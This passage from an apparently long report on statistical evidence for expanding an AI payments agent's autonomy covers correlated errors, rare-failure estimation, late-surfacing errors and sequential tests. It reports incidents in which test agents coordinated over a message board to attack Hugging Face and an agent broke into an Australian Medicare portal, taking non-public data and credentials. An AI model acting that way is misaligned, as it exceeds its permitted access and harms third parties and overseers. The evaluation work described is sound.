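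In the second incident, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their failures were not independent, because the agents learned of the attack from the same board and gave each other tasks. Of 30 agents whose records METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to one coordinating agent. Many also shared a motive, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

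The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, for example, 3.5% attacked. Neither percentage describes how an isolated agent would behave. By the design effect formula, even a correlation of 0.1 would make 1,200 agents equivalent to about ten independent ones.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that they communicated through a shared store of software packages. The owner of a payments agent should likewise check whether one payment can affect another. For example, if the agent saves a wrong account number in the supplier database, every later payment to that supplier will go to the wrong account.

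Errors that arrive together can also make a dangerous agent look safe. Suppose an agent has a true error rate of 1% but always makes its wrong payments in batches of 20. It will still make about 21 wrong payments a year on average, in roughly one batch. Its chance of getting through 299 payments without an error is then about 86%, compared with 5% if the errors were independent. If a batch occurs during the trial, the owner should record it as one failure with one cause when judging how much evidence there is, but count all 20 payments against the harm budget.

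### Repeated runs of the same task

Replaying the same high-risk payments gives an owner some new information, because AI agents vary from run to run, but probably less than testing new payments would. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran their coding agents at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose the same words every time, scores still varied between runs, but much less than they varied between tasks.

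One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. If every attempt had been independent, it would have solved only about 0.5% of tasks all five times and 88% at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 15.5% all five times and 52.9% at least once. The agent could reliably solve some tasks and hardly ever solve others, so running a task again mostly repeated the earlier results.

Suppose the payments owner replays 30 payments ten times each and the agent makes no errors in 300 runs. If runs of the same payment have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs carry as much information as about 55 different payments, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 5.3%. At a correlation close to 1, they would carry little more information than one run of each of the 30 payments. Repeated runs can show how consistently the agent handles those payments,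 but not how it handles other kinds.

### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Repeated runs are more useful for estimating how likely a model is to fail on one particular input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures across many more queries than they had tested. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will probably look safe in a single test, but a service that receives many such queries will eventually give a harmful answer.

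The method first estimates *p*, the chance of a harmful answer, for each test query. It converts each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and keeps the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts that the highest scores will rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten scores and extends it to estimate how likely the worst query in a larger set is to produce a harmful answer.

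Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider set of tests, they forecast only the worst query; 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error in those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

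The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes, and they note that attackers may adapt. A payments company would have the same problem forecasting fraud losses from last year's invoices.

Later methods try to estimate a small failure probability for a single input with fewer attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies oversampling and reweighting to a model's answers, a technique called importance sampling. The method alters a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered model, and weights each harmful answer by how much less likely it was from the original. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, each 1,000 times as likely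 as from the original. The 50 answers then count as 0.05, and the estimated probability for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer attempts. However, rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one model and a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate of that probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to other wordings, as many runs of one payment are to other payments.

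Examples of rarer failures are hard to find at all. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, warns that methods that search for inputs that trigger a failure often find none for the rarest failures and estimate their probability as zero. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event more common and then reweight its answers. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

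That is impressive for events that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, but the conditions were favourable. Yang and colleagues used small models and mostly artificial events, such as the appearance of a particular word, so that they could calculate the true probabilities independently. Nobody has such a reference value for the chance that an agent pays a fraudster.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They start many answers at once, pause them at intervals, copy some that seem to be heading towards failure and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the final estimate remains unbiased. In three categories of harmful request with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average of five estimates differed from the reference value by 14% to 26%. With the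 same number of attempts, the method of Angell and colleagues was off by 31% to 129%.

Single estimates were less dependable when failures were rarer. For an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the average of 40 estimates from the best version was within 1% of the reference value, but their reported spread was larger than that average. The reference value was also uncertain, because it came from about a million ordinary attempts, which would have included only about 13 failures.

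Liu and colleagues also tested widening the definition of failure after the samples were collected. With the widest definition, reusing samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because that method had concentrated on failures under the old definition. The best versions of the new method were within about 2%. An owner who oversamples one kind of wrong payment and later decides to count another could also get an estimate that is too low.

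None of these methods can yet replace the 299 clean payments. The methods of Angell, Yang and Liu and their colleagues need access to a model's internal workings, which a company that rents a commercial model usually lacks. The tests also measured single answers to fixed inputs, while a payments agent takes many steps and responds to what it finds. The owner could still use the idea of a failure probability for each case by replaying a few hundred past payments 100 times each. This could reveal payments that the agent gets wrong only occasionally, which a single replay would probably miss. The auditors could then oversample those kinds of payment in the live trial.

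## How long to observe

The owner can estimate the length of a trial by dividing the number of cases needed by the number that arrive each week. The same calculation can turn mileage requirements for driverless cars into many years of driving. At 40 high-risk payments a week, a 1% ceiling takes 7.5 weeks without errors, and a 0.1% ceiling takes about 75. Missed errors and related errors both lengthen the trial, and their effects multiply. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and the design effect is 2.9, the 1% ceiling requires about 1,080 clean payments instead of 299, and the trial takes 27 weeks.

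The count sets only a minimum, because the work changes over the year and some errors take months to come to light.

### Conditions the trial needs to include

A trial of 7.5 weeks always includes a month-end, but if it starts on a random date, it has only a 57% chance of including the end of a quarter and a 14% chance of including the end of the financial year. An agent might make errors in 0.5% of high-risk payments for 48 weeks of the year and in 8% during the four weeks around the year-end, when invoices arrive late and managers authorise exceptions. Its annual error rate would be about 1.1%, which is over the owner's limit. A trial that missed those four weeks would measure 0.5%, however many payments it included.

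One quarter-end also provides little evidence about other quarter-ends, because the same backlog or temporary employee may affect many of the payments made in those few days.

Some conditions occur at unpredictable times. Suppose the bank's payment system fails twice a year on average. A 7.5-week trial then has a 75% chance of including no failure. The trial would have to last 18 months to have a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Few owners will wait that long, but they can simulate a failure or keep requiring the clerk's approval whenever the bank's system is down.

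The people around the agent change too. According to *Guidance for Industry*, a guideline on monitoring the safety of medicines after approval, what is known about a drug's safety can change as more people, and different kinds of people, take it. Soon after launch, a much larger population may use the drug than in the clinical trials, and in different settings. Similarly, the departments that volunteer for a payments trial may have the tidiest invoices. The owner can avoid that problem by including every department from the start. It is harder to prepare for fraudsters who send more forgeries once they learn that no clerk reads the invoices, because this happens only after the trial.

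The owner should therefore set both a minimum period and a minimum number of payments, and stop adding cases only when the trial has reached both. Fourteen weeks would be a sensible minimum period here. No quarter is longer than 92 days, so 14 weeks always include a quarter-end, and the trial would collect about 560 high-risk payments in that time.

### Errors that surface late

A forged invoice may fool both the agent and the auditor, so that nobody notices the error until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. To allow for such errors, the owner can divide the observation window into an intake period, when new payments enter the trial, and a follow-up period, when none enter but the owner still counts any error that surfaces in the earlier payments. The MASAI trial followed women after screening for the same reason.

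Suppose the owner finds out about errors only when they surface on their own, and half surface within 30 days of the payment. If a hidden error has the same chance of surfacing each day, half of those still hidden will surface in the next 30 days, and so on. The share still hidden *t* days after the payment is 2^(−*t*/30).

In a trial that closes after eight weeks, a payment made on the first day has had 56 days for an error to surface, but one made on the last day has had almost none. Averaging over payments spread evenly across an intake period of *T* days gives

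hidden share = [1 − 2^(−*T*/30)] / [(*T*/30) × ln 2].

With *T* = 56, the hidden share is 0.726/1.294, or 56%, so only about 44% of the errors have been observed. If the owner stops the intake and waits another 60 days, the hidden share halves twice, to 14%, and about 86% of the errors have been observed.

The hidden errors make a bad agent more likely to pass. An agent handles 320 high-risk payments in eight weeks. The table shows how often an agent with a true error rate of 1% would process all of them with no visible error.

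| Follow-up after eight weeks of intake | Errors that have surfaced | Chance of a false pass | Total window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 24% | 8 weeks |
| 30 days | 72% | 10% | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 86% | 6% | 17 weeks |
| 90 days | 93% | 5% | 21 weeks |

Auditing reduces the problem but does not remove it. If auditors catch 80% of errors immediately and the rest surface on the schedule above, about 89% of all errors will have been found when the trial closes and 97% after 60 more days.

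The owner could also skip the follow-up and take in payments for longer. Without audits, 13 weeks of intake would bring the chance of a false pass below 5%, because errors in the earliest payments would have had three months to appear. This is faster than eight weeks of intake with 90 days of follow-up, but it requires 520 payments instead of 320. It also depends heavily on the assumption that half of all errors surface within 30 days. If that took 60 days, the chance of a false pass would rise to about 14%.

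The company can estimate the delay from its past errors by comparing the date of each wrong payment with the date somebody noticed it. It should use payments at least a year old. Among last month's payments, the only errors on record are those somebody noticed within a month, so recent records make the delay look shorter than it is.

When some errors have surfaced, the owner can use the delay in detecting errors to estimate how many are still to come. If 44% of errors are expected to have surfaced by now, three visible errors suggest a total of about seven. This estimate doesn't work for a clean record, because zero divided by 0.44 is still zero. The owner then has to wait, and deciding early because the count looks good would add the separate problem of checking results before a trial ends.

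Each error should be assigned to the date of the payment, regardless of when someone discovers the error. A mistake from week three that surfaces in week 15 therefore counts toward the trial, but a mistake that surfaces in week two doesn't count if the payment was made before the trial began.

For the payments agent, 14 weeks of intake and 60 days of follow-up make a window of a little over five months. Even without audits, about 90% of errors would surface in that time. The owner could then allow one error among the 560 payments and still keep the chance of a false pass at about 4%.

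### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system without permission, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August. The company was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and the model was supposed to use published statistics.

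Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another health agency. Early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message on 11 September, 12 weeks after the breach.

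An eight-week trial that began on 1 June would have closed on 26 July with no sign of this error. Sixty days of follow-up would have been long enough to include it, but only because the July attack on Hugging Face had prompted OpenAI to review its earlier tests. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency.

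The assumption that a hidden error is equally likely to surface on any day fits poorly here, because such errors may stay hidden until somebody searches for them and then surface in large numbers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and its review covers about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to tests from November 2025, so some errors may come to light a year after they happened.

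A payments owner can plan the search instead of waiting for another incident. Before the follow-up ends, the company could ask every supplier in the trial to confirm which payments it received. This would reveal many wrong transfers that suppliers had not yet reported, but it would miss a forged invoice in the name of a supplier that was owed nothing.

Better monitoring can greatly shorten the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. If an owner improves monitoring in a similar way halfway through a trial, the error count may rise even though the agent is no worse.

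It can take longer to establish how serious an error was than to establish that it happened. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. According to IT-Online, the company later said that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. An owner who grades errors by harm should therefore recheck the grades at the end of the follow-up period.

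### When the agent changes during the trial

A new model, prompt or tool can change how the agent reads an invoice. The payments before and after such a change come from two different agents, so their combined record may not describe either one.

A supplier may also withdraw a commercial model before the trial ends. The table shows the lowest ceiling a clean trial could support if the owner reserves the last 60 days of a version's life for follow-up and every error surfaces by the end of that period.

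| Life of the version | Time left for intake | High-risk payments | Lowest ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.4 weeks | 177 | 1.7% |
| 6 months | 17.4 weeks | 697 | 0.43% |
| 1 year | 43.4 weeks | 1,737 | 0.17% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because each trial ends on the day the supplier withdraws the version, when the result is no longer useful. Testing against a 1% ceiling takes about 16 weeks of intake and follow-up, so a version that lasts six months would leave the company only ten weeks to benefit from a pass. For a 0.1% ceiling, the same version would have to stay in service for more than a year and a half before the owner could decide anything. The owner should ask the supplier for the withdrawal date before planning the trial.

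One option is to freeze the agent, keeping the same model, prompt and tools until the follow-up ends. This assumes that the supplier doesn't change the model, which the owner can check by replaying a fixed set of past payments every week and looking for changes in the results. The company may also have to leave a known fault in place, or break the freeze to repair a security hole. The freeze has to continue after the trial, because once the company installs a new model, the record describes an agent that the company no longer uses.

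Another option is to restart the count after every change. This requires no assumption about how similar the versions are, but the trial will never finish if each count is interrupted by another change. Restarting also gives a bad agent more chances to pass. Suppose the owner rewrites the prompt after each error and begins a new count of 299 payments. If none of the rewrites helps and the true error rate stays at 1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is about 22%. The owner should therefore limit the number of restarts in advance and report every abandoned count.

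The owner can also carry over part of the old record, but adding the two counts is unsafe. If the old version made 200 clean payments and the new one made 99, the total is 299, but the new version's 99 payments alone do not rule out an error rate of 3%.

A comparison test can justify using the old version's record to judge a new version. The new version can make an error only where the old one also did or where the two act differently, so its error rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the share of payments on which they differ. Suppose the old version made 750 high-risk payments without an error, and both versions take the same action when the owner replays 1,000 past payments. The old version's error rate is then below 0.49% and the share of differing payments is below 0.37%, each at 97.5% confidence. Adding these bounds puts the new version's error rate below 0.86% at 95% confidence.

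The method works here only because the old record was better than it needed to be. After 299 clean payments, the bound at 97.5% confidence is 1.23%, which is over the limit even before adding any difference between the versions. The test is also demanding because even the same version may not repeat all its actions. The owner can ignore differences in which the new version is right, but one new error among the 1,000 replayed payments would raise the total bound to about 1.05%, just over the limit.

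The comparison also shares the limits of any replay. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work on a task for a long time. Monitoring of that use revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and added new tests. According to OpenAI, the model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more opportunities to take actions that users had not authorised. A replay that stops when the agent proposes a payment could miss this kind of fault.

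Shadow running comes closer to real use. The new version receives live payments and its proposals are recorded, but only the old version can act. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades. Shadow running revealed 40% of the faults in new versions, all of which isolated tests had missed, though this figure may not apply to other systems because some of the upgrades had faults deliberately built in. When the robot simply installed each upgrade, it completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With staged checks, it completed 67.4% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations. These results show why a higher overall success rate is a bad reason to carry over a safety record.

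After some changes, no earlier evidence can be carried over. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening authority one step at a time within a class of action and does not let evidence from one class count toward another. If a new tool lets the payments agent edit suppliers' bank details, the agent's record of making payments is no evidence of how well it makes those edits.

### Observation periods for drugs and aircraft

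Drug regulators treat the number of people exposed and the length of their exposure as separate requirements. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline, covers drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, most of them for a short time. Usually, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year.

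If none of 1,500 people has a particular reaction, the upper bound on its rate is 0.2% by the exact formula. For 100 people the bound is 3%, the figure the guideline gives for serious reactions over one year. Regulators accept much weaker evidence about the later months because most reactions first appear within the first few months. The six-month group shows whether common reactions become more or less frequent with time. The one-year group is included because some serious reactions may begin only after six months, too late to appear in 1,500 people who each took the drug for three months.

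An AI agent can also fail late. Suppose the payments agent keeps notes about each supplier and consults them before paying. A wrong note from the first month might do no harm until an annual contract comes up for renewal. Ten copies of the agent running for one month would handle as many payments as one copy running for ten months, but only the longer trial could reveal this error.

The guideline recommends more people or longer exposure when there is a specific reason to expect late reactions, such as results in animals or experience with a related drug. Similarly, an owner could extend the trial if an earlier version of the agent failed after months of good work. Under the guideline, regulators do not expect trials before approval to characterise reactions that affect fewer than one person in 1,000, so a company that needs a 0.1% ceiling is seeking evidence at about the limit of what regulators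 expect from trials alone.

Aviation regulators extend permission in steps. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine, it must reach an airport on the other one. The rules for extended operations, known as ETOPS, therefore limit how many minutes of flying time it may be from a suitable airport. *Appendix K*, a standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, normally requires a combination of airplane and engine to have 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet. For approval up to 120 minutes, the combination must average no more than 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over 12 months.

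A hundred aircraft flying 12 hours a day would accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in 104 days, so a large fleet can reach the total before its engines have been through a winter. But the next step, approval for 180 minutes, normally also takes at least a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, a document on the Boeing 777. The FAA allows flights beyond 180 minutes only for airlines that already hold 180-minute authority for the same airplane-engine combination.

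Under these rules, the FAA may also accept fewer than 250,000 hours if other factors compensate, including experience with a different airplane, but the new airplane must supply a significant part of the total. In 1994, the FAA set conditions under which the Boeing 777 could receive 180-minute approval on entering service, without the usual flying record. This is a precedent for letting tests replace time in service, but it would be harder to justify for an AI agent because engineers understand how engines fail far better than how language models fail.

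The shutdown limit is less strict than the payments owner's rule in one respect, because it applies to the observed rate instead of an upper confidence bound. If all 250,000 hours fell within the 12 months, a fleet exactly at the limit would average 12.5 shutdowns, and it would meet the standard if it had 12. The upper bound after 12 shutdowns is about 0.078 per 1,000 hours, more than 50% above the limit. The bound would be below 0.05 only if the fleet had six or fewer shutdowns.

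That leniency is easier to accept because the aircraft can still land on its other engine, whereas the payments agent would have no backup once the clerk stopped checking. Observation also continues after approval. A regulation quoted by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair businesses, requires manufacturers to give airlines the service information needed to keep the world fleet's 12-month shutdown rate within the limit.

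## Checking the results before the trial ends

The owner of the payments agent can watch the error count throughout a trial that lasts more than five months. But if the owner keeps checking and stops at the first good result, perhaps in week eight, a bad agent has more chances to pass.

### Repeated looks

The observed error rate drifts up and down by chance as cases accumulate. In a fixed trial, the owner checks it once, on a date set in advance. An owner who can stop at any time will tend to stop when the rate happens to be low, and will miss the later errors that would have raised it again.

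In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated checking raises the false positive rate of ordinary significance tests. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) reproduced their figures for yes-or-no outcomes by simulation. When there was no real effect and the researcher tested at the 5% level after every observation, 17% of trials had produced a false positive by the 50th observation, 23% by the 100th and 26% by the 150th.

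Checking the results fewer times raises the risk of a false positive by less, but not much less. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson's two-page note for doctors showed that ten unadjusted checks raise a 5% risk to nearly 20%. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brings the overall risk back to 5%.

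The payments trial has the same problem. If the owner recalculates the exact upper bound after every payment and passes the agent as soon as it falls below 1%, the agent can pass after 299 payments with no errors, after 473 with one, after 628 with two, and so on. Any one of these rules alone would give an agent with a 1% error rate about a 5% chance of passing. Using them all raises that chance to about 11% within 19 weeks and 17% within a year. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes software teams doing much the same when they watch a reliability dashboard and release an agent once the number looks good enough.

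### Clean runs with restarts

Another common rule expands an agent's autonomy after *N* clean cases in a row and restarts the count after an error. In *Earned, Not Configured*, shyanming suggests such a run as one of several conditions, along with a minimum sample and a minimum period. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because restarting the count discards past errors along with past progress.

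The average number of cases an agent needs follows from a short argument. Let *E*(*k*) be the average number needed to reach *k* clean cases in a row. An agent that has just reached *k* handles one more case. With probability 1 − *p* it reaches *k* + 1, and with probability *p* it makes an error and starts again from zero. Therefore

*E*(*k* + 1) = *E*(*k*) + 1 + *p* × *E*(*k* + 1), so *E*(*k* + 1) = [*E*(*k*) + 1] / (1 − *p*).

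Starting from *E*(0) = 0 and applying this *N* times gives

*E*(*N*) = [(1 − *p*)^(−*N*) − 1] / *p*.

| True error rate | Average payments to reach 10 in a row | Average payments to reach 299 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 410 (10 weeks) |
| 1% | 11 | 1,919 (48 weeks) |
| 2% | 11 | about 21,000 (10 years) |
| 10% | 19 | practically never |
| 50% | 2,046 (about a year) | practically never |

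Any agent that sometimes gets a payment right will pass eventually. If passing takes a run of ten correct payments, the default in one product described earlier, even an agent that gets half its payments wrong will pass in about a year on average. Requiring a run of 299 screens out unsafe agents much better, because an agent with a 2% error rate would need a decade to pass. But an agent at the 1% limit still has about a 67% chance of passing within a year, compared with 5% in a single trial of 299 payments.

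### Wald's sequential test

An owner can check after every payment without increasing the risk if the rule accounts for those checks from the start. The statistician Abraham Wald published the best-known method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It compares two error rates, in this case the tolerable 1% and the 0.2% of a clearly good agent. After each payment, the owner updates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is at 0.2% than at 1%.

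The ratio starts at 1. A clean payment multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or 1.0081, and an error multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. For a false pass chance of 5% and a false refusal chance of 20%, Wald's thresholds are

pass at (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16, and refuse at 0.20/(1 − 0.05) = 0.21.

The trial continues while the ratio is between those values. An agent with no errors passes after ln 16 / ln 1.0081 payments, which comes to 345 when calculated without rounding. Each error divides the ratio by five, which takes another 200 clean payments to make up, so an agent with one error needs 545 clean payments to pass. An agent is refused if it makes one error in the first seven payments or two in the first 208.

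Wald's thresholds are approximate, and they are less accurate when errors are rare because each error moves the ratio so far. By exact calculation, an agent with a 1% error rate passes this test 5.5% of the time, and an agent with a 0.2% error rate fails it 11% of the time. Raising the pass mark from 16 to 20 lowers the chance of a false pass to 4.4%, and an agent that makes no errors then passes after 373 payments.

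Wald's test needs the fewest cases on average of any test with the same two error probabilities, provided the true rate is one of the two being compared. *AgentAssay* uses it to check whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109, while Wald's needs about 52 on average if the agent is still at 90%. The paper gives an average of 34 if the agent has fallen to 80%, but Wald's formula gives about 54.

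*agent-risk* (2026), which analyses how much live testing a change to an agent requires, gives a lower bound on the average number of live cases any valid test needs. With error rates of 1% and 0.2% and the owner's two risk limits, the bound is 396 payments for the better agent. Any vendor who claims to establish the same thing from 100 payments must be relying on other evidence or accepting more risk.

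Wald's test also has no fixed end. With the pass mark at 20, about 8% of agents with a 0.2% error rate and 16% of those with a 0.5% rate would still have no result after 775 payments. The owner can set a maximum length in advance and refuse any agent that hasn't passed by then. This cannot raise the chance of a false pass, but it will turn away a few more good agents.

### Group-sequential plans

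Few owners need to decide after every payment. A group-sequential plan lets the owner check the results a few times, on dates fixed in advance, and divides the 5% chance of a false pass among those checks. Statisticians call this error spending. The single trial of 299 payments uses the whole 5% at once, so an owner who wants a second chance later has to require more than 299 clean payments at the first check.

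One plan for the payments agent has three looks:

| Look | High-risk payments so far | Errors allowed | False pass chance spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 10 | 400 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Week 14 | 560 | 1 | 3.2% |
| Week 18 | 720 | 2 | 4.3% |

To find the amount spent at the second look, the owner calculates the chance that an agent with a 1% error rate makes exactly one error in the first 400 payments and none in the next 160. The calculation excludes agents with no errors in the first 400 because they have already passed. The third look works the same way. A third error at any point ends the trial, because the agent can no longer pass.

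Medical researchers have argued about how to divide the 5% among the looks. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's method requires very strong evidence at first, and its threshold at the last look is almost as lenient as that of a single test. Lan and DeMets later made the schedule flexible by setting how much of the risk a trial may have used by each stage, so researchers don't have to fix the number of looks in advance. Gluud and Thorlund report that most trial statisticians favoured the conservative approaches by the late 1990s or early 2000s. The conservative approach also suits the payments agent, because an early pass would rest on the fewest months of work.

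### Confidence sequences

An owner who cannot commit to a schedule for checking the results can use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The owner can then check the results after every payment and stop the trial for any reason.

A betting argument explains how this is possible. Imagine the owner starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is at least 1%. Each clean payment multiplies the money by 1.0081 and each error cuts it to a fifth, the same factors as in Wald's test. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

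0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At higher error rates the owner loses money on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) calls a quantity like this an e-process if its average is at most 1 whenever the owner chooses to stop. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20. The owner can pass the agent whenever the money reaches $20, which takes 373 payments for a clean record.

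A bet against 1% tests only that ceiling. To get a full confidence sequence, the owner runs a separate bet against every possible error rate, and the upper bound is the highest rate that no bet has ruled out. The simplest version spreads each bet evenly over all the alternatives. After 299 clean payments, its upper bound is 2.9%, compared with 1% for a single planned look, and it takes 984 clean payments to reach 1%. Before the trial starts, the owner should therefore choose a bet that suits a good agent.

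*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, which uses e-processes to certify multi-agent systems, notes two limits. The guarantee requires the claim under test to hold for each case, given everything that happened before it. A payments agent with a 1% overall error rate whose errors come in batches would violate this, because its risk between batches is far below 1%. The certificate is also permanent. In a test of the paper's software, a certified process kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures. A pass means the agent's past record was good enough, so the owner needs separate monitoring to detect later decline.

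The next table compares the methods for the payments agent. Each keeps the chance of a false pass at or below 5%, and the first two stop at the third error.

| Method | Payments needed with no errors | Average if true rate is 0.2% | Average if true rate is 1% | Chance of refusing a 0.2% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trial, up to two errors | 628 | 603 | 294 | 13% |
| Three looks | 400 | 497 | 291 | 15% |
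| Wald's test, pass mark 20 | 373 | 505 | 246 | 11% |
| Bet against 1%, no refusal | 373 | 624 | usually never ends | none, given unlimited time |

Three looks shorten a good agent's trial by about as many payments as Wald's test does, and the trial cannot last more than 18 weeks, so the three-look plan is the best choice for most owners. The open-ended bet takes longer on average and is worth using only if the owner expects to look at unpredictable times.

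Even with these savings, the trial still has to include a quarter-end, and the owner still has to wait for late errors. At each look, the owner should count only payments made at least 60 days earlier. This would move the week-10 decision in the three-look plan to about week 19.

### Stopping for harm and expanding early

The limits on checking results early apply only to decisions to pass the agent. The owner can check for harm every day and stop the agent without adding to the 5% risk of passing a bad one, because an extra rule for stopping can only reduce the number of bad agents that pass. This holds provided a stopped agent doesn't return with a fresh count.

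Frequent checks for harm stop some good agents, so the threshold for pausing needs thought. Pausing the trial whenever the agent makes two errors in its first 200 high-risk payments would stop an agent with a 3% error rate 98% of the time, one with a 1% rate about 60% of the time, and one with a 0.2% rate 6% of the time. The owner can reasonably pause on evidence much too weak to justify expansion, because a mistaken pause takes some clerk time and an investigation, while a mistaken expansion may go unnoticed for months.

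Several designs for AI agents include this asymmetry. In *The Digital Apprentice*, a person must authorise each promotion, but the system demotes the agent automatically when quality falls. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a cloud provider's network. They lose autonomy for a category of incident if their failure rate in that category passes a threshold. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to giving advice only.

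Waiting also has drawbacks. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, raises the ethical problem that the evidence may show which treatment is better long before a trial ends, while patients continue to receive the worse one. Inteq Group, a consultancy, makes a similar argument about business, saying that companies keep agents at the recommendation stage because nobody wants to sign the memo that gives the agents authority, and that nobody reports the lost value.

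For the payments agent, keeping clerk approval for ten more weeks would cost $5,000 if a clerk takes 15 minutes to check each high-risk payment and costs $50 an hour. Over the same period, a clerk who catches 80% of errors would prevent about $64,000 in losses if the agent's error rate is 1%, and about $12,800 if it is 0.2%. Saving clerk time alone is therefore a poor reason to expand early here, though faster payments might be a better one.

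The objection is much stronger when the current arrangement harms people, for example when a slow manual process delays urgent care. In that case, the owner should openly accept a higher chance of a false pass before the trial starts. At 10%, a clean trial needs only 230 cases. An owner who still claims a 5% chance but stops when the results look good is also accepting more risk, without knowing how much.

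Some statisticians reject adjusting for early looks at the data. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued that data should be interpreted only by how probable they are under each hypothesis, not by error rates over imagined repetitions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a similar principle to tests of language models. A Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so it remains valid whatever made the researcher stop.

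This is correct, but it does not control how often an agent with a given error rate passes. Suppose the owner treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and stops once there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. The Bayesian guarantee is that, among agents drawn from that prior, at least 95% of those that pass would have error rates below 1%. An agent at exactly 1% would still pass about 17% of the time within a year. Real agents do not come from that prior, and if an owner tested many agents close to the limit, more than 5% of those that passed would be bad. *Knowing When to Stop* is mainly about describing a model's performance precisely, and the approach is better suited to that.

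### Promotion on recent correction rates

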